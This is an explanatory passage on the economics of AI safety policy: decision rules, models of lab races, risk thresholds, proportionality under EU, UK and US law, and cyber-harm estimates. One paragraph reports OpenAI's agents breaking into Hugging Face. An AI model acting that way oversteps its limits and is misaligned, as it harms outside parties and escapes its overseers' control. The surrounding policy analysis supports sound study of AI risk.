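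In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but finds it attractive under four conditions.

- The worst cases are very bad and reasonably likely.
- They are very unlikely, but so bad that removing them is still worth the cost.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a situation that economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight.
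- The probabilities may have fat tails, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than they appear.

Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support removing the worst case without a special rule. Only the third condition is a reason to abandon expected value. The fourth is a reason to include extreme outcomes in the calculation.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses the philosopher John Rawls's version of the third condition. Maximin is most plausible when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. The first brings $100 or a bullet, and the second $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would sensibly choose the second,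 because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

Sunstein objects that policy choices are rarely like this. Ruling out AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. People dying of a disease that AI might help cure care a lot about those gains.

Maximin can also fail to support the safety measures its defenders want. In the six-month example, the worst case for the program is that it costs $9.1 trillion and does nothing. Extinction remains possible with or without the program, so maximin favors saving the money. Maximin supports a safety measure only if the measure removes the worst case, and most measures only make it less likely. Tokson's argument is really about reducing a probability, which expected value can account for.

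Defenders of maximin also need some view of the probabilities to decide which worst cases to consider. Gardiner limits the rule to realistic threats. Tokson points out that a majority of AI experts in a survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. (In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was that high for only one of the three questions.) If these estimates are good enough to show that the threat is serious, they also provide some guidance on how much to give up to reduce it.

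A range of probabilities is often enough to make the decision. The six-month program breaks even at a 27% chance of working, so the government should adopt it if all believable estimates are between 30% and 60%, and reject it if they are all between 5% and 20%. If they run from 10% to 50%, the expected-value answer depends on which probability in the range is chosen. The government can then look for more information or prefer a policy that works at both ends of the range.

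### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable to guide policy, and prefer measures that are worth having under a wide range of views about that risk. Many such measures make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. Stronger computer security, for instance, protects hospitals from ordinary criminals even if AI never becomes very dangerous.

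Gans describes spending of this kind as insurance. Training and social security would help workers who lose their jobs to automation. A library could protect the historical record from AI forgeries by giving its documents date stamps today that nobody can alter. These investments also make AI safer to adopt, because they reduce the damage it can do. In the reversible version of Gans's model, halving the possible damage from 4 to 2 raises the highest probability of harm at which full adoption is worthwhile from 39% to 66%. But adopting AI early just to learn about its harms becomes less valuable, because there is less damage to avoid.

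Paté-Cornell treats resilience as part of risk analysis, since planners have to anticipate how things could go wrong to prepare a response. An expected-value model can also include resilience. Suppose, using invented figures, that a resilience package costs $0.5 trillion and brings $1.5 trillion in benefits whether or not the testing program works. If the government has to choose between the package and the testing program, the decision rules lead to different choices.

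| $ trillion | Testing program | Resilience package | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain if testing works | +24.9 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Net gain if testing does nothing | −9.1 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Expected value, 30% chance that testing works | +1.1 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Expected value, 10% chance that testing works | −5.7 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 10.1 | 23.9 | 24.9 |

Maximin favors the resilience package because it gains $1 trillion in either case. Minimax regret favors the testing program because missing a successful program would cost so much. Expected value favors testing very slightly at a 30% chance of success and resilience clearly at 10%. The switch comes at just under 30%, and near that point it is easy to defend choosing the policy that never loses money. If the benefits of the two policies simply add up and the chance of success is 30%, the government should adopt both.

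A rule of adopting only policies that work in every scenario would exclude the testing program even if it had a 90% chance of success and an expected gain of $21.5 trillion. Resilience also protects less well against extinction than against smaller disasters, because nobody would be left to recover. It can still lower the risk of extinction by stopping a smaller disaster from growing, but an analyst has to estimate that effect, as with any other safety measure.

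## Allowing for competition and other responses

A plan that is best for one decision-maker can fail once others react to it. If one company delays a release to make it safer, a rival may get ahead. If researchers make AI safer, companies may release it sooner. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much risk a measure removes after everyone has responded to it.

Even without rivals, a developer has too little reason to spend on safety, because it pays the whole cost of a safety measure but suffers only part of the harm the measure prevents. Economists call the part that falls on other people an externality. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion can cut the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points for $10 billion. If extinction costs $3,400 trillion, as in the earlier example, the cut is worth $340 billion to Americans. But shareholders have only $2 trillion to lose, so it is worth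 $200 million to them. To break even, the company would need the $10 billion to cut the risk by 1,700 times as much as the public would need.

### Racing to build AI first

When developers compete, a careful one may also lose first place. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

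A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so

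probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher μ makes it safer, because cutting corners helps less when capability matters more.

If all teams can see each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut its own safety enough to discourage the runner-up. Let Δ be the gap between the two teams' capabilities and s the leader's safety level. The runner-up could win by lowering its safety to s − Δ, and its payoff would also be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), so it gives up if s is at most Δ/e. The next table shows results from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with μ = 2.

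| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

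Armstrong and colleagues conclude that AI development is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to take more risk. This is a limited argument against transparency, because each team in the model chooses its safety level only once and so cannot slow down after seeing a rival slow down.

### Cheaper computing and help for laggards

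Governments can influence a race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning. With X_p units of computing for performance and X_s for safety, its performance p and its odds s of avoiding a disaster are

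p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here θ represents the safety tax. The higher it is, the more safety work a developer needs to offset a gain in performance.

If a developer doubles both uses of computing, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Doubling both uses raises that chance to 93% if θ = 0 but lowers it to 86% if θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive computing improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. The GPU tax that Jones suggested to fund safety could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous, apart from the effect of the safety spending itself.

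When the safety tax is high, helping a weaker developer catch up lowers safety, because the developers become more evenly matched and both cut corners on safety. Subsidizing the stronger developer is better because the subsidy lets it be careful, but if the tax is very high, it is best to subsidize neither. If the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because a developer that is far behind has more reason to cut corners.

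Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire, since its rival may cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy avoids this by making competition hopeless for the rival, provided the subsidized developer cares about performance only as a way to win. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of inputs, but did not prove them in general.

Helping a laggard may work better if it persuades the laggard to leave the race. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, finds that a leader will sometimes share discoveries for this purpose, even when neither side can verify that the other is keeping an agreement. Whether this works depends on the size of the leader's advantage.

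### When companies would slow down by themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the companies' top speed. While the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits has hazard rate λ. At top speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

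The main result is easiest to see if λ is constant. When both companies race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster happens. When both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard. Both companies therefore prefer pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If a company's rival will race regardless, slowing to the pace of safety lowers the company's profit growth by (1 − g)α and the hazard it faces by λ, so the company slows only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

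For illustration, let α be 20% a year, β 10% and g one-half.

- If the hazard is below 5% a year, permanent pacing cannot last, because either company would gain by racing.
- If it is between 5% and 10%, the companies may end up either pacing or racing. Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone if the other always races.
- If it is above 10%, pacing can last and all-out racing cannot.

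A hazard rate of 5% a year gives a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Companies that stand to lose only their profits may therefore race ahead despite risks the public would not accept.

Faster safety progress favors pacing because companies give up less growth. But a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth.

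Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same hazard of 5.5% and discount rate of 12%, pacing can last only if companies cannot hide their progress for more than about a year and a half. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track progress inside companies. Their conclusion about information differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because the companies in their model can respond to what they learn. Transparency is therefore most useful while companies can still change speed.

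*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, a company faces the same expected loss whether or not it deploys first, so only the prize affects its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can lower the risk for both companies. The models differ on whether one competitor's restraint makes everyone safer, and policymakers can look for evidence on that question.

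### The number of companies and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This helps explain why some AI leaders invest heavily in the technology while warning about it and calling for regulation. A rule that binds everyone would reduce the pressure on each of them to race.

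Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few firms, limits on computing power can therefore increase the risk, because they leave firms less to spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slower and a cautious public AI project can all help in some circumstances.

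In *Competitively irresponsible*, an earlier paper by one member of the team, Polborn (2025) finds the opposite: the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of risk-taking can last. A government considering mergers should therefore not assume that having fewer competitors always makes AI safer.

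### One lab's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically compares restraint by one lab with a rule for all labs. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each lab also devotes 5% of its computing power to safety and uses what remains to serve customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

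If the labs had to choose one pace together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the total hazard by at least the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25%. A lab deciding alone accepts it only if the cut is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The second is 7.5%, because a slower lab also loses some of its chance of winning. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

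With these inputs, competing labs use half of their computing power for capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A rule binding all the labs would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%. If the delay could last at most 12 months, for example because a foreign rival would catch up, the rule would lower the probability only to 47%.

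If just one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

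If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs delay publication and leave out some findings, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

These percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose κ so that competing labs would use half of their computing power for research, so the model cannot show how fast real labs would go. But even if full-speed development carries only a 25% risk, a lab deciding alone still requires a cut in hazard about seven times as large as the common rule does.

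### Safer methods and riskier releases

Developers may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain disappears.

Companies' responses can sometimes cancel the whole gain from safety research. In the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose researchers lower the hazard of outrunning safety from 12% a year to 4%. At 12%, the companies could keep pace with safety and face no hazard. At 4%, they cannot keep doing so, and the better technology could therefore raise the actual hazard from zero to 4% a year.

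The same can happen with a single developer. Suppose it will release a system if the risk of catastrophe is at most 5%, while the public would accept only 1%. Safety research lowers the risk from 20% to 4%. This removes 16 percentage points of risk if the developer would have released the system anyway, but adds 4 if it would not have. Counting only the risk, the research is worthwhile if the chance of release without it was above 20%. A rule against releasing systems with more than a 1% risk would prevent this problem, because the research could no longer lead to a release the public would reject.

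### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a four-premise argument that safety measures can do harm by postponing failure until AI is more powerful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet might break a bone, while a fall from higher up might kill her.

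- AI will have a serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

An optimist can argue that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that each step toward perfection is harder than the last, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous. This reply is strongest if the possible harm has no limit. If extinction is the worst outcome, then once AI can kill everyone, a later failure is no worse than an earlier one, and postponing it gives people more years of life.

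Some measures also reduce the damage from a failure. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such handles might be a good idea. But they warn that measures to limit damage may also delay failures or make their timing more variable, and that late failures could do more damage than the measures prevent in early ones.

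The argument is weakest in comparing only first failures, when what matters is the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but it is still right to save it if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, because an early one might prompt people to prevent them.

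The result therefore depends on q, the probability that an early failure would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a safety measure prevents the early failure and cuts the chance of an eventual catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Without the measure, the early failure happens and the chance of catastrophe is 20% × (1 − q). Ignoring the much smaller harm from the early failure, the measure makes things worse only if q is above 50%. But if the measure only hides the problem and leaves the eventual risk at 20%, almost any chance of learning from the early failure makes the measure harmful. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid fixes that only hide problems in weak systems, but not to reject methods that keep working as AI becomes more powerful.

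There is a little evidence about q. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in coding and cybersecurity. The break-in killed nobody, and a failure that killed people might lead to a longer pause.

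### Whether to slow down alone

Many people in industry and government oppose slowing down alone because a less careful rival could take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this fear among US labs and policymakers, who worry about China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

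Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, argues that the AI race may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side does best by waiting if the other also waits. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose the country assigns a value of 1 to a surviving world that it leads and 0.5 to one that its rival leads. If neither rushes, it expects a world worth 0.75, halfway between them. If both rush, each country has an even chance of being first.

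| Expected value for the country | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country should wait if it thinks there is more than a 46% chance that its rival will wait too. If it valued a world led by its rival less than a ninth as much as one it led itself, it would do better to rush whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

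The chance that the rival waits also depends on what the country does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in a country's own interest. A visible and credible slowdown could make them less likely to race, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find for firms. But Carlsmith warns that a rival who doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do, and that restraint could hand power to authoritarian governments.

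Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind, so the objection about less careful rivals hardly applies. Dropping out is harder to justify because the remaining developers still pose a risk, though the developer that drops out can share its safety research with them. The case for dropping out is strongest when rivals are about as careful as that developer and are likely to slow down in response.

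### Recalculating a measure's value

An analyst can include these responses by splitting the total risk according to who builds the system first. The analyst estimates each side's chance of being first and the risk if that side is first, adjusts these estimates for how each side would respond, and then recalculates the total risk and the measure's value.

Take the six-month testing program, which costs the United States $9.1 trillion. Suppose that without it, US developers have an 80% chance of being first, with a 4% risk of extinction if they are. The risk is 9% if a foreign rival is first. The total risk is

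0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%.

The program lowers the risk from US systems to 3%. The next table shows the program's value under several invented responses, with its cost held constant.

| Response to the program | Chance that US developers are first | Risk if the rival is first | Total risk | Net value ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 9% | 4.2% | +18.1 |
| Rival gains a little ground | 75% | 9% | 4.5% | +7.9 |
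| Rival gains more ground | 70% | 9% | 4.8% | −2.3 |
| Rival gains more ground and cuts corners | 70% | 10% | 5.1% | −12.5 |
| Rival adopts similar tests and delays too | 80% | 7% | 3.8% | +31.7 |

If the rival does not change its own safety, the program breaks even when it lowers the chance that US developers are first by about nine percentage points. The government can then ask intelligence agencies and industry experts whether a six-month delay would lower the chance by that much, which is easier to answer than how the whole race will end. If they expect the chance to fall to 70%, the government should reject the program if it would be acting alone but adopt it if the rival will do the same. Persuading the rival to match the program would then be worth $31.7 trillion to the United States, about three and a half times what the program costs.

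## Setting restrictions in proportion to the risk

A restriction is proportionate if the risk it removes justifies its burden and no lighter restriction would serve the same purpose. A restriction with a positive expected value can still fail this test, because a lighter one might remove the same risk or because it might burden a million harmless users to stop twenty harmful ones. Lawmakers, regulators and AI companies judge proportionality in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same AI model.

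### Legal standards

The Treaty on European Union forbids EU institutions to go further than necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. When the EU's courts apply this principle, they check that a measure is suitable for its aim, that a less burdensome measure would not work equally well, and that the burden is not excessive compared with the aim. The EU's AI Act uses the same idea for the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the Act's requirement that measures to manage the risks from these models "shall be proportionate to the risks" and reflect the severity and probability of those risks.

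UK safety law favors protection more strongly than US rulemaking does. It requires an organization to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. US agencies generally have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and can use break-even analysis when they cannot estimate the benefits.

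Suppose the six-month testing program, which costs $9.1 trillion, would cut the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. That cut is worth $6.8 trillion, less than the program costs, so the program fails the US test. It passes the UK test if a regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than, say, three times the benefit. That threshold lowers the risk reduction needed to justify the program from 0.27 percentage points to 0.09.

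Whether the six-month program passes the EU test depends on the alternatives. If researchers could run equally good tests in one month, at a cost of about $1.6 trillion, the six-month program would fail however large the risk was. The one-month program would pass in all three places.

### Comparing the harm prevented with the benefits lost

Many AI systems are useful to most people and dangerous in the hands of a few. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the resulting problem the misuse-use tradeoff, because almost any restriction on misuse also hinders legitimate use. They judge a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

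value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use).

(The paper's prose inverts the definition of targetedness, but its equation is correct.) The product is the harm the restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

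One of the paper's cases is MegaSyn, an AI system for drug discovery that normally penalizes toxic molecules. In 2021, two researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

Suppose a company offers a similar system online. It receives a million legitimate requests a year, worth $1,000 each, and 20 malicious ones, each with an expected harm of $10 million. The legitimate requests are worth $1 billion in total and the total expected harm from the malicious ones is $200 million, so the value ratio is 0.2.

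A ban blocks every request, but a filter could block only molecules above a certain toxicity and let researchers apply for approval to see them, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest. Suppose a researcher who has to apply loses a fifth of the value of the request. The next table compares the ban with a narrow filter and a stricter one.

| | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests caught | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Ratio | Net gain |
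|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100% | 100% | $200 million | $1,000 million | 0.2 | −$800 million |
| Narrow filter | 80% | 2% | $160 million | $4 million | 40 | $156 million |
| Stricter filter | 95% | 10% | $190 million | $20 million | 9.5 | $170 million |

The ban fails and both filters pass. The narrow filter has the higher ratio, but the stricter filter has the larger net gain. The ratio doesn't measure scale, so it shows whether a restriction is worthwhile but not which of several worthwhile restrictions is best. If each malicious request did $60 million of harm, even the ban would pass, with a ratio of 1.2 and a net gain of $200 million, but the stricter filter would have a net gain of $1.12 billion.

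The consequences for people a filter catches by mistake can matter as much as the filter's accuracy. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool that caught 26% of AI-generated text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. A toxicity filter with those error rates would have a ratio of only 0.58 if it refused every request it caught, but 2.9 with the approval process.

These figures also assume that a blocked user gives up. MegaSyn's creators used public data and software, so a determined attacker could build something similar. If half the attackers did, the harm prevented and every ratio in the table would fall by half.

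Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that apply later, such as detecting harmful content or punishing offenders, because the user's intent is clearer by then. A phishing email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter on a chatbot would struggle to stop one without the other. They favor restricting the capability itself when later measures would not work well enough, the possible harm is large, and a targeted method exists. Chemical weapons are a good candidate because it is hard to limit the damage once someone has used them.

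### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Regulators in other industries often set a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler and colleagues give the example of UK nuclear power, where the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from each plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

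AI would do badly under such a rule. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. That averages about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the UK's upper limit, although severe disempowerment might not kill anyone.

A fixed limit of this kind ignores benefits. A limit copied from nuclear power would rule out the 4.9% extinction risk that is acceptable in Jones's model in exchange for faster growth (with a curvature of 2), however large AI's benefits were. A regulator can allow for larger benefits by setting a looser limit, but then has to decide how much looser. Maritime regulators borrowed the ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may miss much of AI's benefit to society, such as scientific discoveries.

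Existing limits offer little guidance because they differ enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few derived them from a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Developers can test for such an ability, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse it and how well others would defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely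 mainly on the latter.

Few companies have completed the first step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the published thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's then-current framework at 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has yet published a universally accepted set of thresholds, although governments made this a goal at the 2024 Seoul summit.

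A company can set a capability threshold too strictly if it ignores how unlikely the harm is, or too loosely if it ignores how many people will have access. Companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model, ten releases that each raise a risk by 10% may all look acceptable, although together they raise it by 159%.

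### The $1 billion benchmark

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds for harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal activity.

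The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, release information about their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act also selects models by computing power, with a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but it is easy to check, and regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely.

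SB 53 sets the size of disaster that developers have to plan for, not a limit on expected harm. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't specify a probability. A 1% chance of a $1 billion incident has an expected cost of only $10 million. The law's thresholds for deaths and property damage also imply different values. At $10 million per statistical life, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, half the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

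### Estimating the cyber harm from a release

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what it would take to use such a benchmark as a limit on expected harm. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack, and for each type they calculate

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

They then estimate how much harm a model would add if anyone could use it through a public online service. For other kinds of release, they multiply that estimate by an exposure factor. The factor is 2 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. It is close to zero if only the developer's own staff can use the model.

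Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten trials, so they give the extra attempts a 60% chance of success. The added harm is

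0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The same formula can convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold. To keep the added harm from this type of attack below $1 billion, the extra attempts must succeed no more than 5% of the time. If only vetted customers could use the model, the exposure factor for these criminals would be 0.009. The added harm would then be only $180 million even if every extra attempt succeeded, so the right capability threshold depends on who has access.

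The next table gives the total for all ten types of attack. Anterola and colleagues scaled their inputs to match an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Who can use the model | Added yearly harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
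| Anyone, through an online service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

On the central estimate, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to reduce the added harm to $1 billion. Across the confidence interval, that percentage ranges from about 0.7% to 7%.

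The figure for public access exceeds $1 billion in every column, and it remains above that under quite different assumptions about the attacks. The next table uses the central estimate of cybercrime. Its first two rows and last row come from the paper, and the others are calculated with the paper's formula.

| Assumption | Added yearly harm with public access |
|---|---|
| Central case | $67.9 billion |
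| The model never completes an attack on a large company | $49.9 billion |
| It completes 8.4% of them, as a step-by-step estimate suggests | $52.4 billion |
| It always completes them | $79.9 billion |
| Gangs that already attack large companies also use it, and succeed 60% of the time | $97.9 billion |
| AI defenses cancel three-quarters of the added phishing, scams and other common crime | $30.7 billion |

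This stability is also a weakness, because a $1 billion limit on this measure would rule out public access to much weaker models too. Even if the model never completed an attack on a large company, the added harm would be about 50 times the benchmark, since 73% of the central total comes from common crimes that need much less skill. Like the nuclear limits, the central figure counts only harm, so it leaves out the benefits of helping defenders find and repair weaknesses and of the model's other uses.

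Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their total also measures a different quantity from the one in SB 53. Their $67.9 billion adds up a year of mostly small crimes, while the law concerns single incidents. Only two of their ten types of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average, and their inputs imply that public access adds one attack of those two types about every 380 years. Some attacks of other types would also exceed $1 billion, so the true rate of attacks that large would be higher, but the yearly total is little help in estimating it.

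The result for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends on exposure factors that Anterola and colleagues describe as uncited assumptions. If vetting let through just over three times as much misuse as they assume, the central estimate of added harm would exceed $1 billion. They treat the factors as targets for auditors to check, using evidence such as how often false identities pass the vetting and how often users get around the safeguards.

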